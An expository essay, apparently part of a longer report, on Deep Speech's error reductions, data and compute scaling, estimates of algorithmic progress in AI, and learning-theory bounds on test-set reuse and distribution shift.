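The constant of 5.6 isn't a limit on speech recognition in general either, because it comes from one network of a fixed size. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports a similar experiment on parts of the same English data. Letter errors roughly halved with each tenfold increase in data, but Deep Speech 2 departed from the power law on the larger samples. Large networks of another design were easier to train on those samples.

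In relative terms, more data helped about equally in quiet and in noise. The noisy error rate was 74% higher than the ordinary one with 120 hours of training data and 61% higher with 12,000 hours. The absolute gap shrank from 21.7 points to 5.1. But random sampling keeps the mixture of speakers, microphones and noise roughly the same, so the experiment measures the effect of adding more of the same kind of speech. Amodei and colleagues suspected that adding new speakers and settings would matter as much as adding hours, but they lacked the labels to check.

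The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the additional data in 2015 reduced errors. The first system had about 7,400 hours of transcribed speech available and the second had 11,940. At the rate errors fell in the upper part of the table, the extra hours should cut them by 8–10%. The new recordings could have helped more if they were also more varied.

### Noise on purpose

Baidu's team thought it impractical to collect enough transcribed speech in noisy places, so it mixed noise into quiet recordings. A network can memorise and subtract a short noise track that repeats, so the team layered many different clips from public videos. It rejected clips whose balance of frequencies differed too much from that of real noisy recordings. People also change their voices in loud places, so the team recorded some people while playing noise through their headphones.

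Hannun and colleagues tested the method by training one network on 5,000 hours of speech and another on the same speech with noisy versions added. On 100 noisy utterances, the first network's error rate was 28.7% and the second's was 22.6%, a reduction of 21%. On 100 quiet utterances, the rates were almost equal, at 9.2% and 9.0%. The utterances came from only ten speakers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the added noisy speech was the only difference between the two networks.

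The full 2014 system and Google's commercial service were also nearly equal on quiet speech, with error rates of 6.56% and 6.64%. On noisy speech, the rates were 19.1% and 30.5%. Baidu designed the test and counted only utterances for which every service returned some text, so the results exclude failures to respond. Even so, testing only on quiet speech would not have revealed this large difference.

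For Deep Speech 2, the team added noise to a random 40% of the training utterances. A larger share made the network harder to train, and a smaller share left it weaker in noisy conditions. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition in English and Mandarin*, give signal-to-noise ratios from 0 decibels, where the noise is as strong as the speech, to 30 decibels, where it is barely noticeable. The team added new noise on every pass through the data. The network had therefore trained on noisy speech, so the CHiME results measure how well it coped with different recordings of a familiar problem.

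### Faster experiments

Training one of these networks on a single graphics processor would have taken three to six weeks. Amodei and colleagues spread the work over 8 or 16 processors and rewrote the software that combined their results, which cut the time to three to five days. They also moved the calculation of the training objective onto the graphics processors, which saved 95 minutes on each pass through the English data.

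Faster training doesn't make a given network more accurate, so an ablation can't assign it a share of the 43%, but it does let a team run more experiments in a year. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a team can run about 90 a year when each takes four days, but only about a dozen when each takes a month. Hannun (2021) named progress in graphics processors as one of three main causes of the decade's improvement in speech recognition, along with large transcribed datasets and better algorithms and network designs. The Baidu case suggests that faster processors also helped researchers find the better designs.

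### Results on read, accented and noisy speech

The final comparison covers eleven public test sets. The team did not tune either system to the conditions in them. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, provided the human scores.

| Test set | DS1 | Deep Speech 2 | Relative reduction | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal 1992 (read) | 4.94% | 3.60% | 27% | 5.03% |
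| Wall Street Journal 1993 (read) | 6.94% | 4.98% | 28% | 8.08% |
| LibriSpeech clean (read) | 7.89% | 5.33% | 32% | 5.83% |
| LibriSpeech other (read) | 21.74% | 13.25% | 39% | 12.69% |
| VoxForge American-Canadian | 15.01% | 7.55% | 50% | 4.85% |
| VoxForge Commonwealth | 28.46% | 13.56% | 52% | 8.15% |
| VoxForge European | 31.20% | 17.55% | 44% | 12.76% |
| VoxForge Indian | 45.35% | 22.44% | 51% | 22.15% |
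| CHiME, no noise | 6.30% | 3.34% | 47% | 3.46% |
| CHiME, real noise | 67.94% | 21.79% | 68% | 11.84% |
| CHiME, simulated noise | 80.27% | 45.05% | 44% | 31.33% |

Errors fell on every set, and they fell by more on most of the harder sets than on read news. If the team had only tuned its system to clean, read speech, the larger drop would more likely have been on read news.

In the CHiME tests, the same speakers read the same sentences with and without noise, so the effect of noise can be measured directly. Real noise multiplied the error rate by 10.8 for DS1 and by 6.5 for Deep Speech 2, so the new system had become better at coping with real noise as well as better overall. With simulated noise, the factor rose from 12.7 to 13.5. Results on noisy speech can thus depend on how the test makers produced the noise. Even after the 68% reduction, Deep Speech 2 still got more than one word in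 five wrong in real noise.

### What the accent results can support

VoxForge is a collection of clean recordings of speakers with many accents reading aloud. The team drew 1,024 examples for each of four accent groups. The Commonwealth group includes British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents, and the European group covers speakers from countries where English isn't the first language.

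Between DS1 and Deep Speech 2, the gap in error rate between the Indian and American-Canadian groups fell from 30.3 to 14.9 percentage points. But the Indian group's error rate remained about three times the American-Canadian rate (3.02 times with DS1 and 2.97 times with Deep Speech 2).

The American-Canadian group's error rate fell by 50%, about as much as the Indian group's, although North American accents were already the easiest for the system. Much of the improvement on VoxForge may therefore have come from better handling of its recordings in general rather than of unfamiliar accents.

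The results also don't test accents that were new to the system. Amodei and colleagues attributed the gains to more accented training data and a network that could make use of it. A related Baidu paper, *Learning Multiscale Features Directly From Waveforms* (2016), also lists accented speech among the sources of a 12,000-hour training collection. The team didn't list VoxForge among its training datasets, so the recordings were probably new, but similar accents may have been well represented. To measure transfer to an unseen accent, the team would have had to leave that accent out of training and then test on it.

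It is also unclear how much of the accent gain came from the data. The team wrote that it trained all the models it reported on the full dataset. If that includes DS1, the accent gains came entirely from the better network. But the remark about more accented data suggests that DS1 was trained on the smaller 2014 collection. In that case data, depth, normalisation, convolution and size all changed together, and the LibriSpeech results are harder to interpret too, because the data added in 2015 included 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. The development-set experiments don't have this problem, but they didn't separate results by accent.

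In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, Hannun, who worked on both systems, doubted that more data alone would solve the problem of accents. He estimated that a good recogniser for American English needed upwards of 5,000 hours of transcribed speech, and nobody could collect that much for every dialect of every language. Later tests are a better guide to how newer systems handle accents, but the evidence in this case supports improvement on accents that the training data probably covered.

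### The human scores

Two workers transcribed each clip, which typically lasted about five seconds, and the team kept the better transcript. The workers could replay a clip as often as they liked and spent about 27 seconds on each. Keeping the better transcript favours the humans, but most of the workers lived in the United States.

This matters most for Indian speech, where Deep Speech 2 and the workers had almost the same error rate, 22.4% and 22.2%. The workers' error rate for Indian speakers was 4.6 times their rate for American and Canadian speakers, a larger ratio than Deep Speech 2's. Hannun expected transcribers from a region to do much better on its accents, so Indian transcribers might well have beaten Deep Speech 2 easily.

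The human scores on read news are also doubtful. Deep Speech 2 beat Baidu's workers on both Wall Street Journal sets, but a reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the work in 2016, found the comparison unconvincing. Earlier research had measured human error rates of 1–2% on Wall Street Journal tests, against 5–8% for Baidu's workers. By that older standard, the system was still behind people on clean, read speech. The reviewer also asked what the team had done to keep test material out of such a large training collection, since any overlap would affect only the machine's scores.

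In Mandarin, the team compared the system with two human baselines on short utterances resembling voice queries. On 250 utterances, a single transcriber got 9.7% of the characters wrong, compared with 5.7% for the system. On 100 other utterances, five people working together had an error rate of 4.0%, compared with 3.7% for the system. The gap fell from 4 percentage points to 0.3, which could easily be chance with only 100 utterances.

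## Statistical decompositions: how much comes from data, compute and algorithms

Baidu's team retrained its networks to measure what each change contributed. Researchers who study a whole field instead fit equations to the results of many models. These equations describe how error falls as data or computing power grows, and the researchers attribute the remaining improvement to better methods.

### How error falls with data

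Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for four kinds of task on larger and larger random samples of the same data, using about 50 years of graphics-processor time. The results followed a power law with an added constant, like the curve that fitted Deep Speech 2's ordinary error rates:

error = a × N^(−b) + c

N is the number of training examples, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets its steepness. The constant c is the error that more data can't remove, such as error from wrong test labels or a model that is too small.

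While c is small, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. The measured slopes give very different requirements:

| Task and measure | b | Data needed to halve the measure |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, right label not among five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| ImageNet photographs, first guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech, wrong letters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation, wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 225 times |
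| English text, loss in predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The last row uses a different kind of measure, loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct next word a low probability. A small fall in loss can matter a lot. Even the two ImageNet rows have quite different slopes, though they score the same networks on the same photographs, so the apparent value of more data depends partly on the scoring rule.

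The formula also fails for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image models did little better than guessing.

Better designs lowered a but left b almost unchanged, which was the most important result for the history of the field. Two quite different recurrent networks learned to predict words with nearly the same slope, and a better training procedure lowered the curve for predicting letters by about 5%. If b never changes, a better design saves the same proportion of data at every scale, and a single multiplier per year can describe a field's progress. Later estimates relied on this assumption, which researchers now dispute.

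### Algorithmic progress as a fall in compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers define algorithmic progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. This measure usually includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Both are remainders, so both include any errors in measuring the other inputs.

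Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They took AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and looked for the least compute that would match its accuracy with later designs. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold. To turn a fold reduction into a halving time, divide the time elapsed by the number of halvings:

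halving time = months elapsed / log₂(fold reduction)

A 44-fold fall over seven years is 5.46 halvings, or about one every 15 months, close to the reported 16 months.

The share of progress credited to algorithms depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. If the target is so hard that the old design might never reach it, better methods seem to explain almost everything. Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold estimate might strongly understate progress, because it leaves out the work that made AlexNet's accuracy possible.

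In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute requirement for ImageNet halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives the same result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which means the requirement fell by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, each year.

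For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They began with a formula that has separate terms for the number of parameters P and the amount of data D:

loss = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that remains however large P and D are. They then replaced P and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the release year, so that a 2023 model behaves like a larger 2012 model trained on more data. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They also tried letting the exponents α and β change over time, but left this out of the main model because the estimated changes were so small.

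### Why recent estimates run from 2 to 60 times a year

Three estimates from late 2025 differ widely on how much the required compute falls each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study led by Epoch AI, estimated a factor of about 6. Aaron Scher of MIRI, an AI-risk research institute, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a factor of 2.1, but over a longer period.

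| Estimate | What it compares | What it holds fixed | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models at each date | The benefit of extra compute, at every scale | 6 (range 1–50) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | The models that reached each score with the least compute so far | The score | 16–60 | 2–3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Old and new methods, retrained | The training text and the loss to reach | 2.1 | 11 months |

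The differences matter for rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses such rules, quotes a range of 3 to 60. The compute needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in just over four years at a factor of 3 a year, and in less than 14 months at 60.

Ho and colleagues first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the Epoch Capabilities Index is based. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

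C = k × ln F + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b now stands for the quality of the methods. To measure k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They had only twelve, in three families of Meta's Llama models, and these gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

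Most of the uncertainty comes from k, as a rough calculation shows. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year, which accounts for k × ln 5 of the rise. With the k of 0.20 estimated from the Llama 2 models, the rest of the rise implies that better methods cut the compute required by a factor of about 3 a year. With the k of 0.12 estimated from the Llama 3.1 models, the same 0.55-unit rise implies a factor of about 20.

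Scher's method does not require k. Scher took a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 a year, depending on the score. The median factor was 16 and the weighted average, taken on a logarithmic scale, was 57.

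The slope of 30,000 shows how much a few models can affect the results. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that score, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with an estimated compute of roughly a tenth as much. Methods are very unlikely to have improved tenfold in a week. Excluding this score level lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. When Scher instead reran the whole analysis without Grok 3 and another large model, the average was 44 and the median was still 16, so the median is the safer figure.

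Scher also measured something different, which is how fast others catch up with a capability once someone has reached it. Followers know that the goal is attainable, and they can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. Scher counts the savings from distillation as progress, while Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate. Estimates of catch-up speed differ less than the headline numbers suggest. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues drew lines as Scher did and got a median of about 10, with a range from 2 to 400. A critic who called Scher's method unreliable still expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold over the next year, compared with Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

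### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with methods from different years and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The methods ranged from the LSTM, a recurrent network widely used before 2017, to a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. All the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped, as batch normalisation and SortaGrad did at Baidu. Including published estimates for changes they hadn't tested raised the total to 76. The 2024 study of language models implies a 22,000-fold reduction over the same period.

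Much of this gap disappeared when they set a harder target. At a lower loss, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29, because the two curves have different slopes. If the LSTM's reducible loss falls as compute^(−p) and the Transformer's as compute^(−q), then

saving ∝ compute^(q/p − 1)

With equal slopes, the exponent is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. Hestness and colleagues found equal slopes, but the networks they compared on language were all recurrent. The Transformer has a steeper slope than recurrent networks, so its advantage grows with scale.

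Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which divides compute better between model size and data, cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a saving of about 3,400-fold, within a factor of seven of 22,000. For models still trained with 10^16 operations, the saving over the decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

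When slopes differ, the rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, need about half the compute of ordinary Transformers at any scale. A series of ever-larger models of this type therefore gains no efficiency over time relative to ordinary Transformers, but becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs.

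The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, and the team extrapolates from them to totals at a scale about 100,000 times larger. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 Epoch estimates, accepts that scale matters but points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains that more easily. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

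*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that a single multiplier is wrong but suggests another reason for the pattern. Developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they were scaling up. If compute had grown more slowly, they might have found other methods that help small models more. The experiments can't rule this out, because they test only the methods that people developed.

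### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. They combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

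These two gains overlap, so their combined effect is smaller than their product. Multiplying them gives a factor of 44, but using the newest recipe with the newest data gave a saving of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The split between data and recipe may also be different for large models. Small models have limited capacity to learn from poor text, so careful data selection helps them more, while some recipe changes mainly keep very large training runs from failing.

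The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 collection of web pages. Patel and Han think such material may help little on multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The collections could well have ranked differently on a programming test.

Using selected data can also leave some compute uncounted. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its larger teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's overview, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation saves compute for anyone who has access to a better model, but it doesn't show how little compute a developer would need to reach a new capability first.

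### Training after pre-training, and longer reasoning

Most of these estimates describe pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to correct answers or completed tasks. Reasoning models trained this way write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Writing these steps takes extra compute, called test-time compute, each time someone uses the model.

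Developers publish little about how much compute they use for these later stages, so the estimates are rough. Epoch AI's overview cites an estimate that a conventional model would have needed about ten times the pre-training compute to match early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. At a factor of 6 a year, that equals about 15 months of ordinary progress. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of gains. If so, a decomposition that counted only pre-training compute would attribute all of those gains to better methods, including any that came from using more compute for reinforcement learning.

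The extra reasoning also costs money. Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later. The newer model used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher in its reasoning mode, but it wrote so much more text that it cost more to run. Before post-training, the two models had performed about equally well. The saving in training compute therefore seems to have come mainly from pre-training, and the higher scores from post-training and longer answers.

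One study of prices found that the efficiency of running open models improved by a factor of about 3 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That matches the 2024 estimate for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the agreement is misleading, because the price study's figure concerns the compute used to run a model rather than to train it.

Gains from better harnesses can also be mistaken for gains from better methods. None of the decompositions has a separate term for harnesses, and the results Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources generally came from different set-ups. The effect may be large, since changing the harness alone can shift a SWE-bench score considerably.

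### Inputs that grow together

A regression can divide progress between compute and methods only because the compute used by new models doesn't rise at a fixed rate. If every new model used exactly five times the compute of the model released a year before, compute and methods would always rise together, and the regression could measure only total progress. However, developers with more compute may also have better methods, whereas the 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's overview, Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

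Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with part of this problem by giving each major developer its own term. They analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 with the equation

log-odds of score = constant + compute + release period + developer + remainder

where the score comes from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Progress shared by all developers between the first and last periods was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 0.7 on the same scale. But the best model of the last period had used nearly 5,000 times the compute of the best in the first, which is worth about 2.9. Compute therefore accounts for most of the gain at the frontier. Among smaller models the balance is different, since the compute that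 major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

The remaining variation is large. Even among models from the same developer, and after adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much compute. A study that follows only the most efficient models, as Scher's does, will include many of these exceptional cases, along with any errors in their compute figures.

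Developers may have tuned some of them to the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread between efficient and inefficient models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. Such training could teach a model to solve mathematical problems in general or only problems like those on the test, and the regression would count either as algorithmic progress.

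## Theory: when a gain on a test should hold elsewhere

Theorists can give strong guarantees that a gain on a test will carry over to new items of the same kind, as long as developers don't react to earlier test scores. Their guarantees are much weaker when conditions change, such as when speakers have a new accent.

### One test set, many models

Suppose that developers test a model on n items drawn at random from some source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that its measured error is more than ε away from its true error rate is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k models, the chance that at least one measurement is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

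ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, a single model's measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of its true error with 95% probability. With the same probability, the measured errors of a thousand models are all within 2.3 points, and those of a million models are all within 3.0. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so testing many of them reduces precision only a little.

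But the formula holds only if the developers choose all k models without looking at any test scores. In practice they see a score, change something and test again, which is called adaptive reuse. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how this can inflate a score, using an attack that involves no learning from the data. On a test with two possible labels, the attacker submits k lists of random labels, keeps those that get at least half right, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists for each item. The kept lists are on average slightly better than chance on these particular items, and the vote combines their small advantages. Its accuracy on the test exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n).

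For 10,000 items, a rough calculation gives a false gain of about 7 points after 1,000 random submissions and 21 points after 10,000. The vote would still be right only half the time on new items. If someone had fixed the same numbers of models in advance, the formula above would limit the error to 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 2.5 points for 10,000.

Adaptive reuse can't do much worse than this attack, because a series of tests has a limited number of possible outcomes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that a score on n items can take n + 1 values, so a developer who reacts to every score could end up testing any of about (n + 1)^(k−1) models. Substituting this number for k in the formula gives an error of roughly √(k ln n / 2n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, this is 68 points, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee.

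### Reporting less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what developers can learn from the leaderboard. It publishes a model's error rate, rounded to a multiple of a set step, only if that rate is lower than the previous best by more than the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of 5 percentage points, the published error can improve only about 20 times, however many models people submit, which leaves far fewer possible sequences of published scores.

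The worst-case error then scales as (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 10,000 items and a well-chosen step, the bound is about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 points for a million. This is still loose, but it increases little with more submissions.

The Ladder did much better than its guarantee when Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard of 4,000 labels. Its error stayed within what the luckiest random list would show, about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists. They used a version that sets its own step by requiring a submission to beat the previous best by at least one standard error in a paired comparison.

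They also reran a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, but the ordinary leaderboard had shown little overfitting. The method assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

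Another approach is to add random noise to the answers, which hides the small fluctuations that an attacker would collect. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes work of this kind by Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and four colleagues. In the worst case, such methods support quadratically more models than plain scoring. Ignoring constants, a test set that is safe for 100 adaptively chosen models becomes safe for 10,000. But under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen models. The Ladder avoids this limit because it gives an accurate score only for the best model so far.

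### Why test sets outlast the worst case

Most benchmarks have neither protection, yet researchers who rebuilt ImageNet's test set found little or no overfitting from years of reuse. One explanation is that developers only check whether a new model clearly beats the last one and ignore everything else in the score, which gives them the same protection as the Ladder. Mania and colleagues list two other explanations from earlier work. Developers may make little use of results from long ago, and a test with many possible labels may be harder to overfit than one with two.

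Their explanation is that competing models are very similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. On average, a pair matched in this way on 85% of images, whereas models with the same accuracies and independent errors would match on 62%. Similar models get lucky or unlucky on the same test items, so testing another one adds little risk of a high score through luck, and testing an exact copy adds none.

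Mania and colleagues calculated how many models can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true value. Hoeffding's inequality gives only about 550. An exact calculation for models with 75.6% accuracy gives 257,397, and accounting for the measured similarity between models raises this about fourfold. If the models all get a shared set of easy images right and err independently on the rest, the number reaches about 100 million. The 66 real models don't quite fit that description, but they all classified the same 27.8% of the images correctly.

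These figures are for models fixed in advance, and 100 million is a small number once developers react to scores. Even if developers used each score only to decide whether to keep or drop a change, there would be more than 100 million possible paths after about 27 rounds. Similarity alone therefore can't explain the durability of test sets. The way developers behave must also contribute, and Mania and colleagues likewise expect the full explanation to combine several causes. None of these causes protects against contamination, because all the formulas assume that the models have never seen the test items.

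### A bound for changed conditions

When the items come from a different source, the best-known guarantee is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider models that choose between two labels, train on a source domain and then work in a target domain. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

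Two models of the given type may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference over all pairs of these models. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two domains that any single model of this type can achieve.

Take a model that hears a short clip and decides whether the speaker said "pen" or "pin". It trains on American speakers and has an error rate of 3% on them, and its developers want to use it in Scotland. Suppose that the best joint model gets 2% of American and 4% of Scottish clips wrong, so λ is 6%, and that ½d is 15 points. The bound follows in three steps:

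1. On American clips, the two models disagree at most 5% of the time, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, and 3% + 2% = 5%.
2. On Scottish clips, they can disagree at most 15 points more often, or 20% of the time.
3. The joint model is wrong on 4% of Scottish clips, so the American-trained model is wrong on at most 24%.

Now suppose a year's work halves the American error to 1.5%. The ceiling on the Scottish error falls only from 24% to 22.5%. The actual Scottish error might also have halved, or it might have risen, since the bound allows any value under the ceiling. When the distance between the domains is the largest term in the bound, a large relative gain on the original test therefore guarantees very little elsewhere.

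The distance is usually far more than 15 points. Researchers can estimate it without transcripts by training a model to tell the two domains apart. If the model classifies 90% of the clips from each accent correctly, ½d is at least 80 points, and a ceiling above 80% on the error rate is useless when guessing gives an error rate of 50%. The distance doesn't distinguish differences that cause errors from harmless ones, and accents are often easy to tell apart even when the words are clear.

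The remaining term, λ, is large when the same sound has different correct answers in the two domains. A New Zealander's "pen" can sound like an American's "pin", and a model given only the word, with no clue to the speaker's accent, must get one of them wrong. Estimating λ requires labelled recordings from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out, for their own task, that anyone with enough labelled target data wouldn't need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

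That task was judging whether Amazon reviews of clothing were positive or negative, using models trained partly on reviews of other products. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the bound gave no useful number. Training on more distant products did lead to more errors, as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that source data can stop being useful. With values close to those of the review task, ignoring the source data is best after about 3,130 labelled target examples, however much source data there is. These numbers don't apply directly to speech recognition, which produces whole sentences instead of one of two labels, but the same reasoning suggests why adding more American recordings may do little for a distant accent.

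### Why scores on two tests can line up

The bound applies to one model at a time. When researchers plot many models' accuracies on an original test against their accuracies on a shifted one, the points often fall close to a straight line, a much more regular pattern than the bound requires. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, show that two conditions together are enough to produce this linear trend.

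One condition is that better models get right nearly everything that weaker models get right. Suppose three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% meet this condition perfectly. All three are right on 60% of the items, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. On a new test, these groups change in size. The second group is the gain from the weakest model to the middle one, and the third is the gain from the middle model to the best. If both groups grow or shrink by a similar factor, the gains stay in proportion, and the models' accuracies on the new test, plotted against those on the old one, fall near a line.

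The other condition is that the groups' shares of the test change by similar factors. Otherwise, even perfectly ordered models can end up far from a line. If the three groups become 50%, 40% and 0% of the new test, the models score 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle one is 20 points above the line through the other two.

Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models and a rebuilt version of the test. In every pair of models, the weaker one correctly classified less than 9% of the images while the stronger one got them wrong, and in 76% of pairs this figure was less than 5%. Group sizes changed moderately, so that a group with 10% of the original images could have between 6.4% and 14.6% of the new ones. If the models are perfectly ordered, shifts of that size can put the middle model in the example at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. If the models' errors are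 independent, the same shifts allow scores of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model drops below the weakest.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reaches a similar result in a different way. It treats the two classes as overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points. The shift moves the clouds closer together or further apart, changes their spread, and pushes them in a random direction that the models could not have learned about. Accuracies on the two tests then fall near a line on the probit scale, which resembles log-odds but converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations.

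In one simulation, the slope of this line is 0.7. Ignoring small deviations, a model with 90% accuracy on the original test scores 81.5% on the shifted one, and a model with 95% scores 87.5%. From the first model to the second, error halves on the original test but falls by about a third on the shifted one, from 18.5% to 12.5%. A gain can therefore carry over reliably and still be smaller in relative terms than on the benchmark.

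Both accounts depend on how developers trained the models. A speech recogniser trained on many Indian speakers may do worse than a rival on American calls but still understand Indian callers whom the rival gets wrong. The model that does better on the first test then fails on some calls that the weaker one gets right, and the theory gives no reason to expect scores on the two tests to fall on a line. Mania and Sra suspected something like this of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images. It was the only model they knew of that did better on the rebuilt ImageNet test than the trend predicted. They did not explain why other models are so similar.

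### Rankings and scores

If the points lie near a rising line, the models keep roughly the same order on both tests even though every score changes. Hardt's central argument for benchmarks is that their main scientific product is model rankings rather than scores. Model rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, largely agree with those on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web images, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

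The ImageNot result concerns designs retrained on new data, so it supports the claim that a better design remains better, but it doesn't show that a model trained on ImageNet will work on other pictures. A ranking also doesn't show how much better the winner is, so stable rankings can't confirm that a 43% reduction in errors on one test would be 43% on another. The order of entries with close scores can also be due to luck. When Blum and Hardt compared the leader of the Kaggle competition with the next nine entries on separate data, only two differed significantly from it.

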